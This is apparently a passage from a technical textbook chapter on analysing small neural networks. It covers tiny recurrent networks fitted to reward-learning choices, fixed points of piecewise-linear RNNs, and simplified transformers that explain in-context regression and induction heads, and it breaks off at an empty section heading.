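We can plot the whole hidden state of a recurrent network with only one or two units. We don't first have to reduce its activity to a few variables, as we do with a low-rank network, which may have a thousand units. Researchers have used networks with so few units to study how individual animals and people learn from rewards.

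Modellers train the networks in this work to predict a subject's next choice rather than to make the best one. If a monkey keeps choosing the worse of two options, its network should do the same. These networks still take in the task's events trial by trial and can perform the task in simulation, so we can analyse them in the same way as the networks in earlier sections.

### The phase portrait of a one-unit model

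In a reversal learning task, a subject repeatedly chooses between options A and B. One option pays a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and they sometimes swap without warning. A model with one variable can store only a preference, which we can measure as

L = ln[P(A)/P(B)]

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each option. The subject is indifferent at L = 0 and chooses A about 95 per cent of the time at L = 3.

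After each trial, L changes by an amount that depends on its current value and on the outcome (A or B, rewarded or unrewarded). A phase portrait plots this change against L, with one curve for each of the four outcomes. Because L is the model's entire state, these curves fully describe the model's behaviour.

One classical model comes from reinforcement learning (RL), where the value of an option moves towards the reward it has just produced. In a one-variable version, the value of B is always minus the value of A, and the change in preference is

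ΔL = α(L\* − L)

where α is the learning rate. The target L\* is positive after a rewarded A, equally negative after a rewarded B, and zero after any unrewarded trial. The curves are straight lines with a slope of −α, so we can read the learning rate from the plot. Each line crosses zero at its target. This is a fixed point, where the preference would settle if the same outcome kept occurring.

A Bayesian model instead calculates the probability p that A is currently the better option, using the reward rates and the chance of a swap. In the table, which compares the two models, the RL model has a learning rate of 0.3 and targets of ±3 after a reward. The Bayesian model assumes a 5 per cent chance of a swap on each trial and sets L to 3.6(2p − 1), so that L also settles near ±3.

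| Preference before the trial | RL, A rewarded | RL, A unrewarded | Bayesian, A rewarded | Bayesian, A unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = −3 (prefers B) | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| L = 0 (indifferent) | +0.9 | 0 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| L = 3 (prefers A) | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

When the subject strongly prefers B, a reward for A produces the largest change in the RL model, because L is furthest from its target. The Bayesian model changes less than it would at indifference, because a single reward is weak evidence against a strong belief. When A goes unrewarded, the RL model moves towards indifference, while the Bayesian model moves towards B, because an unrewarded A and a rewarded B are equally strong evidence that B is better.

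Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks that do not assume either rule. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose update we can write as

h(t) = h(t−1) + (1 − z)[n − h(t−1)]

Here h is the unit's activity, n is a target between −1 and 1, and z is a gate between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old activity remains. If z and n are constant for each outcome, this update is the RL rule with a learning rate of 1 − z. In a GRU, both can depend on the current activity, so the curves in the phase portrait can bend. For the one-unit models of animals, Ji-An and colleagues gave each outcome its own weights, and this predicted choices better than sharing the weights did.

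A bend in a curve means the learning rate depends on the current preference. If the fixed points for rewarded choices of A and B lie at different distances from zero, the subject is biased towards one option. If the two curves for unrewarded trials lie apart, the subject tends to repeat or avoid its last choice for reasons other than reward.

The one-unit network for one monkey had all three features. Otherwise, it resembled the RL model more than the Bayesian one, since unrewarded trials moved it towards indifference and unexpected rewards caused large changes. None of the classical models that Ji-An and colleagues tested had the three features, even though researchers had tailored some of them to these tasks.

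### How well tiny networks predict choices

The study covered six reward-learning tasks and eight datasets. In the two-stage task, each choice usually leads to one of two states and occasionally to the other, and the state determines the chance of a reward. In the transition-reversal version, the state each choice usually leads to also swaps from time to time.

| Task | Subjects | Network size that predicted well |
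|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys, 10 mice | 2 units |
| Two-stage | 4 rats, 10 mice | 2 units |
| Transition-reversal two-stage | 17 mice | 4 units |
| Reversal learning with three options | 1,010 people | 5 to 20 units |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 5 to 20 units |
| Original two-stage, with a second choice | 1,961 people | 5 to 20 units |

A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models have 2 to 10. The comparison would be unfair if the network could use its extra parameters to fit noise, so Ji-An and colleagues used nested cross-validation. They divided the animals' data into ten blocks of consecutive trials and set one aside for the final test. They trained on eight of the remaining nine and used the ninth to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty on large weights. They repeated the procedure with different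 blocks in each role.

On the animal data, a network with a given number of units always predicted held-out choices better than every classical model with the same number of variables. The networks also beat Bayesian models with full knowledge of the task, which is evidence that the animals were not behaving optimally. Some of the improvements were small.

Ji-An and colleagues also fitted networks to choices simulated from RL and Bayesian models. The networks predicted these choices no better than the model that had produced them, and the best network had as many units as that model had variables. This makes the animal results more convincing, because it shows that the networks' extra parameters gave them no advantage when the classical model was already correct. The classical models therefore seem to have had the wrong update rules for the animals, even when they had enough variables.

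### What two units can show

The state of a two-unit network is a point on a plane, so the modeller draws a field of arrows for each outcome instead of a curve. For one monkey, the two variables behaved roughly like separate values for A and B. After an unrewarded choice, the chosen option's value moved towards the other option's value, whereas in a standard RL model it would move towards zero.

If A has a value of 0.2, B has a value of 0.6 and the rate is 0.25, an unrewarded choice of A raises A's value to 0.3, whereas the standard rule would lower it to 0.15. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a classical RL model, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than versions in which values decay to zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is a good test of their interpretation of the network, because the rule also worked outside it.

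In the two-stage task, rats and mice sometimes became indifferent between the two choices after a reward that followed a rare transition. An animal that simply repeated rewarded choices would favour the same choice again, while one that used its knowledge of the transitions would favour the other. Among the animals that Ji-An and colleagues compared, those that showed this indifference more strongly tended to perform better (correlation 0.62), but this doesn't show that the indifference improved their performance.

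Phase portraits can also explain networks that learn to earn rewards. Ji-An and colleagues trained such a network on the two-stage task. Its portrait looked much more like that of a one-variable Bayesian model than that of model-based RL, which plans with knowledge of the transitions. Earlier researchers had interpreted similar networks as using model-based RL. The network had several parallel curves for an outcome, instead of the Bayesian model's single curve, because its response also depended slightly on earlier inputs. A plot of preference alone therefore did not capture the network's whole state.

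### The amount of data required

When Ji-An and colleagues trained a network on one subject's data alone, it needed 500 to 3,000 trials to outperform the classical models. Animal experiments often produce that many, but the people in these datasets completed only 150 to 200 trials each.

Knowledge distillation reduces the amount of data needed from each subject. A large "teacher" network first learns to predict the choices of all the subjects, with a label for each subject. A tiny "student" network then learns to match the teacher's choice probabilities for one subject. These probabilities contain more information than the choices, since a single choice of A could come from a subject with a 60 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of choosing it. In the transition-reversal task, a student outperformed the best classical model after about 350 trials from one mouse, compared with 3,000 without distillation.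 This reduction depends on having data from other mice, and a student can't learn an individual habit that the teacher hasn't learned.

Networks of 5 to 20 units predicted human behaviour best, but they were too large to plot. Networks of two to four units still predicted it better than classical models with the same number of variables. Instead of plotting, Ji-An and colleagues took networks with three or four variables and approximated each step's change in preference as a linear function of the current preferences. Their explanations of human behaviour therefore come from smaller networks than the ones that predicted it best.

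### Limiting information instead of units

Another way to get a small model is to give a network more variables than it should need and penalise it for using them. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, passed each variable through a noisy "bottleneck" at every step. The bottleneck multiplies a value x by m and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ, at a cost of

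½(m²x² + σ − 1 − ln σ)

If m = 0 and σ = 1, the output is pure noise and the penalty is zero. For a value of 1, setting m = 1 and the noise variance to 0.01 gives a penalty of about 2.3. Training minimises the prediction error plus β times the total penalty, so a variable carries information from one trial to the next only if this improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

Each variable also has its own small feedforward network to update it, with more bottlenecks on the network's inputs. The modeller can therefore see which past events and other variables affect each update. But in an ordinary RNN, every unit can affect every other unit, and a single process may be spread across all of them.

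As a test, Miller and colleagues simulated an RL agent that stores one value for each of two options, for 1,000 sessions of 500 trials each. They gave their network five variables. After training, three had closed bottlenecks, and the other two closely followed the agent's two values. Each changed only after a choice of its option, as the agent's values do. On data from rats, the method predicted choices about as well as the best known hand-built model and an unrestricted network.

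With this approach the modeller doesn't have to set the number of variables in advance, but does have to choose β. A high β could remove a real process that has only a small effect on choices. The update rules are still neural networks, so the modeller has to plot them to see what they do.

### When people need more memory

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues started with the best classical reinforcement learning model they could find and replaced its parts with neural networks. Their 862 participants chose among four options whose rewards drifted over time, in blocks of 150 trials. The researchers tested how well the models predicted the choices of people whose data were not used in training. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

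| Model | What can affect an option's new value | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL | Its old value and the reward, through a linear formula | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Its old value and the reward, through any function | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The reward and the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | The reward and a learned memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted RNN | Everything | 68.3% |

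All the models also allowed for habits of repeating or switching choices. Letting the update function take any form made almost no difference, and the function that RL-ANN learned was nearly linear. Better predictions required extra information about the other options and especially about the past.

This is compatible with the result that tiny networks beat classical models with the same number of variables, including on a four-option task with drifting rewards. Each unit in those networks can affect the others, whereas RL-ANN updates an option's value without using the values of the other three. Context-ANN removes this restriction without adding a separate memory, and it closes about 60 per cent of the gap between RL-ANN and the unrestricted RNN. Closing the rest of the gap requires more memory, which fits the finding that networks with 5 to 20 units predicted people's behaviour best.

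Memory-ANN is easier to interpret than an unrestricted RNN because the modeller can examine one part at a time. Eckstein and colleagues found that it converted rewards into values through an S-shaped function and did not use the old value. The largest component of its memory changed the steepness of this function, making choices more or less sensitive to reward. The same component was related to people's response times, which were not in the model's training data. This relationship is better evidence for the interpretation than predictive accuracy alone.

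People were more likely to repeat a choice if its reward had just increased. In simulations, Memory-ANN performed the task by itself and reproduced this pattern, whereas RL-ANN showed the opposite. Memory-ANN's memory still has too many dimensions to plot in full.

### Solving a piecewise-linear network

When a network has too many units to plot, we can still find its fixed points exactly if its units are piecewise-linear. Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Multiple Time Scales and Long-Range Dependencies*, used the update

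z(t) = A z(t−1) + W φ(z(t−1)) + C s(t) + h

where z is the hidden state, φ is the ReLU, s is the input and h is a list of biases. The matrix A is diagonal and holds each unit's effect on itself, while W holds the connections between units. If the input is constant, we can include it in h.

At any moment, some units are on (positive) and the others are off. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then φ(z) is just Dz, and the update becomes

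z(t) = (A + WD) z(t−1) + h

This is a linear system for as long as the on/off pattern stays the same. Setting z(t) equal to z(t−1) gives its fixed point:

z\* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹ h

where I is the identity matrix. We then have to check that z\* has the pattern we assumed. If a unit that should be on comes out negative, or one that should be off comes out positive, the full network has no fixed point there. If the pattern is right, the eigenvalues of A + WD tell us whether the fixed point is stable.

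For example, take two units that inhibit each other:

z₁(t) = 0.8z₁(t−1) − 0.4φ(z₂(t−1)) + 0.6

z₂(t) = 0.8z₂(t−1) − 0.4φ(z₁(t−1)) + 0.6

There are four patterns to try.

| Assumed pattern | Solution | Does it match the pattern? | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | (1, 1) | Yes | 0.4 and 1.2, so a saddle |
| Only unit 1 on | (3, −3) | Yes | 0.8 twice, so stable |
| Only unit 2 on | (−3, 3) | Yes | 0.8 twice, so stable |
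| Both off | (3, 3) | No | |

The network can therefore store one bit. We know it has exactly three fixed points, whereas a numerical search could have missed some.

The same method finds cycles, in which the network repeatedly visits a sequence of states. For a cycle of two states, let V₁ and V₂ be the matrices A + WD for the two patterns. Applying the update twice gives

z\* = (I − V₂V₁)⁻¹(V₂ + I)h

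and both states must match their assumed patterns. There are many more combinations to check for longer cycles. A ten-unit network has 1,024 patterns, so a cycle of five states could have any of about 10¹⁵ sequences of patterns.

### Adding two numbers with two units

The formula for z\* fails in any region where A + WD has an eigenvalue of 1, because the inverse doesn't exist there. The region may contain no fixed points or a continuous set of them, and a continuous set can be useful as a memory.

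In the addition problem, one input line carries a random number between 0 and 1 at every step. A second line carries a marker, which is 1 at two of the steps and 0 at the rest. At the end, the network must output the sum of the two marked numbers. Schmidt and colleagues give an exact solution with two units:

z₁(t) = z₁(t−1) + φ(z₂(t−1))

z₂(t) = number(t) + marker(t) − 1

The output is z₁. When the marker is 0, z₂ is zero or negative, so the ReLU blocks the number. When the marker is 1, z₂ equals the number, and unit 1 adds it to the total one step later.

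| Step | Number | Marker | z₂ | z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.3 |

Unit 1 is the one-unit memory with w = 1, and unit 2 acts as its gate. With no input, z₂ stays at −1 and z₁ can have any value, so the network has a line of fixed points. This explains how the network works for every sequence with at least one step after the second marker.

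No recurrent network with piecewise-linear units can solve the equivalent multiplication problem exactly, because after a fixed number of steps its output is a piecewise-linear function of its inputs, and the product of two numbers is not. Adding units can only improve the approximation.

Ordinary training rarely produces such a precise memory, so Schmidt and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for some of the units, leaving the rest free to do other things. The penalty pushes each of these units' connection to itself towards 1, and its bias and incoming connections from other units towards 0. Networks with 40 units, half of them penalised, did better on both addition and multiplication than long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a standard gated design, even though the LSTMs had about four times as many trainable parameters. The penalty is a weaker constraint than fixing the weights,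 and the equations for the fixed points still apply.

### The cost of a complete list

Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so N units have 2ᴺ possible patterns. A network of 100 units has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns, and a computer that checked a million per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to check them all.

*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) showed that low-rank connections make the list far shorter. In a network of rank R, the recurrent activity stays in an R-dimensional space, as in the last section, and most on/off patterns never occur there. For R = 2, this space is a plane, and each unit switches on or off along a straight line in it. A network of 100 units therefore has only as many patterns to check as there are regions between 100 lines in a plane.

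With no lines there is one region. Each new line crosses every earlier line at most once, so the first line adds one region, the second adds at most two, and so on. The total is at most

1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051

Each region requires solving two equations with two unknowns and checking the result, so the same computer would finish in about five milliseconds. The list would be complete even though the network would still have 100 nonlinear units.

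For any fixed rank R, the number of linear systems grows at most in proportion to Nᴿ. The maximum rises quickly with the rank, and 100 units at rank five can produce up to about 79 million regions. Units with more than two straight segments also increase the number. A unit that is flat, then rises, then is flat again has two switching points, so 100 such units could divide the plane into about 20,000 regions.

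Pals and colleagues tested the approach on a rank-two network that had learned to remember an angle after a brief input, using an approximate ring of fixed points. They fitted a second network to the first network's noisy activity, listed all the second network's fixed points and recovered the ring. Their model also includes noise, but only within the same low-dimensional space.

Another option is to limit the number of nonlinear units. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) describes an "almost-linear" RNN in which only some units have a ReLU and the rest are linear. If five units out of 100 have a ReLU, there are only 32 patterns of active and inactive ReLUs to check, and the connectivity matrix can have any rank.

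A complete list of fixed points is most useful when a network runs long enough to settle. It is less useful for the tiny ReLU RNNs that find the second-largest number in a short list, because they have to produce their output after a few steps.

### Searching larger networks

If a network has many ReLU units and is not low-rank, the modeller can search through the patterns without trying them all. One strategy is to pick a pattern at random and solve for its fixed point. If the solution lies in a different region, the modeller tries that region's pattern next. In the mutual-inhibition example, assuming that both units are off gives (3, 3), where both are on. Solving again with both on gives (1, 1), which is a real fixed point.

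Eisenmann and colleagues use an earlier search algorithm called SCYFI, which finds both fixed points and cycles. They report that its running time grows polynomially with the number of units, and often only linearly. Solving the equations gives exact fixed points, so researchers don't have to decide whether a point where the network's state changes very slowly counts as one. But a search that stops before trying every pattern can miss a fixed point.

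### The boundaries between memories

Fixed points show where a network can settle, but not which starting states lead to which memory. The boundary between two memories often consists of the states that flow into a saddle, called the saddle's stable manifold. Eisenmann and colleagues developed an algorithm that traces this boundary in piecewise-linear networks.

Near the saddle, the boundary is flat and lies along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. In the mutual-inhibition example, the eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 0.4, so the boundary near the saddle is the line z₁ = z₂. To extend the boundary, the algorithm picks points on it and runs the network backwards from them into neighbouring regions.

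Running the network backwards is harder than running it forwards because the previous on/off pattern is unknown. For example, the current state might be (0.2, 0.2). If both units were on at the previous step, their values must have been (−1, −1), which is a contradiction because units with negative values are off. If both were off, their values were (−0.5, −0.5), which is consistent. The algorithm guesses a pattern, checks it by running the network forwards, and tries other patterns if the check fails.

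The example is symmetrical, so its whole boundary is the line z₁ = z₂. A single pulse into unit 2 therefore switches the memory from (3, −3) to (−3, 3) only if it is larger than 6. A pulse of 5 moves the state to (3, 2), and the network then returns to (3, −3). In other networks, the boundary can bend where it enters a new region and may also curve within a region. The algorithm fits a flat or curved surface to the points it has found in each region and continues from there.

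The same method can trace the states that flow out of a saddle. If these states cross the saddle's stable manifold, the network has chaotic dynamics, so the modeller can establish chaos from the geometry instead of judging it from irregular activity. Eisenmann and colleagues also used the algorithm to study a network fitted to recordings from a cortical neuron. They assume that every state has only one previous state, which is reasonable for a network that imitates a continuous physical process but may not hold for one trained on a task. The algorithm can also miss part of a boundary if the sampled points don't reach every neighbouring region.

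All these networks update in discrete steps, whereas brain activity changes continuously. Schmidt and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, modellers can convert a piecewise-linear RNN into an equivalent continuous-time system. Within one region, a positive eigenvalue λ becomes a growth rate of ln λ per step, so the saddle's eigenvalue of 1.2 gives a growth rate of 0.18 and the stable states' eigenvalue of 0.8 gives a decay rate of 0.22. A single negative eigenvalue makes the state jump from one side of the fixed point to the other at every step, which no smooth flow along a line can do.

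## Transformers simplified for analysis

The recurrent networks in the earlier sections hold all their memory in one hidden state. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token (a word, part of a word or other item) in its input and combines these vectors using attention. If a prompt contains a few examples of a new task, a trained transformer can often do the task without any change to its weights. Modellers have studied this ability, called in-context learning, in transformers that are simple enough to solve mathematically.

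### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies each token's vector x by three matrices to produce a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every token it can see. The softmax function turns these scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

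The head's output is the weighted sum of the values. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 and values of 10 and 20, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is about 11.2. Raising the first score to 20 makes the output almost exactly 10, so a head can copy a single token's value.

A full transformer has several heads in each layer and adds their outputs to the token's vector. It also passes each vector through a small feed-forward network and normalises it by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Modellers remove some of these parts.

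| What the modeller removes | What becomes easier to solve | What the network loses |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | The output is a sum of products of the inputs, so one formula covers every prompt | Sharp selection of a single token |
| Separate query and key matrices (merged into one) | Fewer weights multiply one another during learning | The learning dynamics that those products cause |
| A trainable value matrix | With no softmax and a merged matrix, the output is linear in the trained weights | The ability to learn what to copy |
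| Feed-forward layers | Attention does all the computing | Nonlinear processing of each token |
| Normalisation | The equations contain no division | A simple way to divide |
| Extra heads | There are fewer possible circuits | The ability to copy from several places at once |

The parts of a transformer that a modeller can remove depend on the task. In-context regression works without a softmax, but the models of induction heads described below keep the softmax because they have to pick out one token among many.

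### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Suppose a prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and its answer yᵢ, followed by a query input whose answer is missing. Within a prompt, every answer is the same linear function of the input, y = w · x, but w changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer w from the examples.

A linear-attention layer can do this if each example has xᵢ as its key and yᵢ as its value, and the query vector is η times the query input. After dividing by N, the output is

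ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

Gradient descent leads to the same formula. The loss on the examples is (1/2N) Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)², and its gradient at w = 0 is −(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step with a learning rate of η therefore moves w from zero to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the dot product of this w with the query input is ŷ. The layer thus computes the prediction that one training step would have produced, while its own weights stay fixed.

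Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the rule is to double the input, and the query is 3. With η = 0.4, the output is 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6, which is correct. If the prompt instead contains (1, 2) twice, the rule is the same, but the output is only 0.2 × (6 + 6) = 2.4.

The step size that gives the right answer is 1 divided by the average squared input. This average is 2.5 in the first prompt and 1 in the second, so the right step sizes are 0.4 and 1. Regression calculates the step size separately for each prompt, whereas the layer uses one η for all of them. Setting η to 1 would correct the second answer but raise the first to 15. More layers could take more steps. In the second prompt, each step of 0.4 removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, so four steps would give 5.2.

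A fixed step works better in long prompts because the average squared input varies less from one prompt to another. If the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1, the average squared input over 50 examples typically differs from 1 by about 20 per cent, and a layer with η = 1 makes errors of the same relative size. With 5,000 examples, the typical error is 2 per cent.

### How the layer learns from many tasks

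The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the training of a single linear-attention layer. They merged the query and key matrices and fixed the value matrix, which leaves

ŷ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · W x_query)

where the trainable matrix W takes the place of η. (A second set of trainable weights is zero in the ideal solution.) The prediction is a complicated function of the prompt but a linear function of W, so training the layer amounts to ordinary linear regression on features of the prompt.

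With one-dimensional inputs, W is a single number. In the two prompts above, ŷ is 15W and 6W, and both targets are 6. Gradient descent with very small steps then follows

dW/dt = 63 − 130.5W

so W = 0.48(1 − e^(−130.5t)) if it starts at zero. The final predictions are 7.2 and 2.9, because no single W can fit both prompts. With more dimensions, the weights have several independent directions, and each approaches its final value exponentially at its own rate. There are no plateaus like those in the deep linear networks, because no trained weight multiplies another.

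Bai and Huang used the solution to study task diversity. Their layer trains on P prompts, each with its own w. In one comparison, the inputs had 10 dimensions and each prompt had 100 examples, so the layer had 110 relevant weights. With P = 10, the layer fitted the training prompts almost perfectly, but its error on new prompts rose during training. With P = 100, that error fell steadily. The predicted curves closely matched simulations.

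A layer trained on too few tasks can memorise the answers without learning a general rule, largely because its training prompts don't determine all of its weights. With D-dimensional inputs, the weight matrix W has D² entries, and each prompt supplies one equation. When D = 10, ten prompts leave 90 of the 100 directions in W undetermined. The number of tasks required therefore grows roughly as D². Each prompt has its own task, so raising the number of prompts, P, increases both the amount of training data and its diversity, and these results can't separate the two effects.

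The model also predicts lower errors on new prompts when the context is longer. A short calculation gives the limit. If the layer trains on unlimited tasks, the smallest possible error, as a share of the variance of the correct answers, is

(D + 1)/(N + D + 1)

For D = 10, this is 10 per cent with 100 examples and 35 per cent with 20. More training tasks can't reduce it further, because it comes from using the same step for every prompt.

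The solution requires the prediction to be linear in the trained weights. Bai and Huang kept this assumption and did not restore the softmax or the separate query and key matrices. These matrices would multiply each other, so plateaus could return. Bai and Huang did remove the penalty on large weights, while fixing the second set of weights at zero. The shift from memorising to generalising looked much the same, but the error on new prompts peaked when P equalled D².

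### Using normalisation to divide

The formula for fitting a straight line with an intercept is

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where u is the query input, x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the examples' inputs and answers, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the answers. For the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), V is 1 and C is 2, so a query of 3 gives 4 + 2 × (3 − 2), or 6. Attention can supply the sums and products, but the formula also requires dividing by V.

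Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, who devised the gradient-step construction, and most researchers after them used methods that approximate the division through repeated multiplication and addition. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, instead used normalisation, an idea he takes from earlier work by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues. Suppose a layer produces the four numbers

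(V, s, −s, −V)

where s is proportional to C(u − x̄) and is tiny compared with V. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2, so normalisation turns s into √2 s/V. If s is 0.01, the result is 0.0035 for V = 4 and 0.0018 for V = 8. The output weights then scale this small number back up.

Hagiwara's hand-built transformer has two layers, two heads per layer and four numbers per token. The first layer subtracts the averages, and the second calculates C and V and divides. This version needs a long prompt because the attention layer includes the query token in its sums. With the inputs 1 and 2 and a query of 3, the first layer would calculate an average input of 3 instead of 1.5. The distortion is small with 50 examples.

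A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), removes this assumption by using a mask to exclude the query from the sums. The remaining approximation requires s to be tiny, so some weights must be extremely large and others close to zero.

Hagiwara then trained networks of the same size on prompts with 50 examples, using the exact regression answer as the target. To see whether these networks divided in the same way, he compared 1/V with the reciprocal of the standard deviation inside the second normalisation step. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of ten runs with the mask and two of ten without it. With the mask, the most accurate run was one of those two. Without it, the most accurate run had a correlation of only 0.51.

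Training can therefore arrive at something like the closed-form solution, but it usually doesn't, and networks with low correlations can also be accurate. Even in the best masked run, the trained network computed the line differently from the hand-built network. The query's position supplied the slope, and the other positions helped supply the constant.

Accuracy alone would not have identified the method, because the best masked run had an average squared error of 0.000058 and four steps of gradient descent had an error of 0.000061. One step had an error of 0.043 at the best step size tried. The evidence against gradient descent is that two layers are probably too few for four steps, since Hagiwara's own construction needs three layers for two steps.

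### A circuit that looks up what came next

Many tasks require finding one relevant token rather than combining all the examples, as regression does. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given "cat red dog blue cat", it predicts "red".

This takes two attention layers. In the first, each position attends to the one before it and stores a copy of that token.

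| Position | Token | Copy stored by the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | none |
| 2 | red | cat |
| 3 | dog | red |
| 4 | blue | dog |
| 5 | cat | blue |

In the second layer, the final "cat" attends to position 2, because the copy stored there matches "cat". The layer then copies the token at that position, "red", to the output. The first layer is needed because matching "cat" against the tokens themselves would lead back to position 1, which contains no information about "red".

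Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on this kind of task. They could read the circuit directly from its weights. One block of first-layer weights made each position attend to the previous one, and one block of second-layer weights matched the query with the stored copies. The other weights contained some noise.

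### From thousands of weights to 19 numbers

To explain how training produces this circuit, Muşat and colleagues simplified the task and the network. Each prompt lists N pairs of an item and a label, then repeats one item, and the network must predict that item's label. Items, labels and position markers are random vectors with D entries, redrawn for every prompt. The network keeps the softmax but has one head per layer, merged query and key matrices, and no value matrices. It also places each layer's output beside the existing vector instead of adding the two, so different kinds of information never mix.

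This network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 if D is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers describe all of them throughout training, whatever the values of D and N. Three of the numbers belong to the first layer, twelve to the second and four to the output.

The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way leaves the prompts just as probable, so the average gradient can't point more towards one direction than another. Consider a block of weights that compares two-dimensional items, with a and b in its top row and c and d below. Reversing the sign of the first coordinate changes b to −b and c to −c. The gradient for the block must stay the same, so its entries for b and c are zero. Swapping the two coordinates shows that its entries for a and d are equal. If the weights start at zero, the block always equals a number times the identity matrix.

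The argument requires the weights to start at exactly zero, the data to have this symmetry, and every training step to use the average gradient over all possible prompts. Muşat and colleagues relaxed the last condition by training with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a sample of prompts. The final weights still had the predicted structure.

Only three of the 19 numbers became large. The first, α, makes each label attend to the item before it. The second, β, makes the final item attend to the label that has stored a matching copy, and the third, γ, sends that label to the output. Together they form the induction head. The proof doesn't cover this reduction from 19 numbers to three, which was observed in training. To test it, Muşat and colleagues trained a network in which only α, β and γ could change. The loss fell in much the same way and slightly sooner, so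 the circuit doesn't need the other 16 numbers to form.

### The order and speed of learning

Because the model has only three trainable numbers, Muşat and colleagues could also calculate how long the circuit takes to form. They counted a number as having emerged once it reached ½, and proved that γ always emerges first, then β, then α. For large N, the time for γ grows in proportion to N and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N², so with twice as many pairs the circuit needs about four times as much training to form.

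The order follows from how strong a signal each part receives. Before training, every attention score is zero, so each position averages the tokens it can see. At the final position, the correct label makes up about 1/(2N + 1) of that average. The network can reduce its loss slightly by sending this average to the output, so γ grows first.

Once γ has grown, attending to the right label in the second layer becomes useful. The untrained first layer already stores a faint copy of each item at its label's position. This signal is also roughly proportional to 1/N, and multiplying the two faint signals gives a slope of about 1/N² for β. When β and γ have both grown, a clearer copy in the first layer helps a great deal, so α rises quickly.

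The threshold of ½ is low. The third label can attend to six tokens, and the share of its attention on the preceding item is e^α/(e^α + 5). This share is 17 per cent before training, 25 per cent at α = ½ and 97 per cent at α = 5. The theorem therefore gives the time at which the circuit starts to form, when it may still perform poorly.

The timing proof assumes that only three numbers can change, but doesn't derive this. It also assumes that all the input vectors are at right angles to one another and that the query always matches the last pair. The network can't use this fixed position, because the position markers are random. Measured learning times followed the quadratic prediction.

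### Matching longer histories

One preceding token is often not enough to determine the next one. In the sequence "A B C D B E A B", an ordinary induction head would find two earlier B's, one followed by C and the other by E. A head that matched the last two tokens would find only the earlier "A B" and predict C.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unveiling Induction Heads* that a two-layer transformer can learn this more general circuit. In their data, each token depends on a fixed set of earlier positions, but the rule that links them changes from sequence to sequence. The first layer's heads copy tokens from several earlier positions, and a feed-forward layer selects which copies to use. The second attention layer then finds earlier places where the selected tokens match those before the token to be predicted, and averages the tokens that came next.

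The feed-forward layer doesn't always select every position that matters. Longer histories carry more information but recur less often in a limited context, so the network has fewer matches to average. Chen and colleagues showed that training selects the set of positions that maximises a measure of information that penalises longer histories. When only one position matters, the result is the ordinary induction head.

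This model keeps the softmax, the multiple heads, a feed-forward layer and a simplified normalisation. These make the proof harder, so Chen and colleagues assumed that training happens in three stages. Training adjusts the feed-forward layer first, then the first attention layer, and finally a single number that controls how sharply the second layer attends. Each head also starts with a slight preference for a different earlier position.

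Chen and colleagues used the stages mainly to simplify the mathematics, and they got similar results when they trained all the weights together. But their proof fixes the order of the stages, so it can't explain which part of a circuit forms first. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, where all three numbers train at once, the second attention layer starts to learn before the first. The two results are compatible because the models have different tasks and starting weights.

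### Competition with memorised associations

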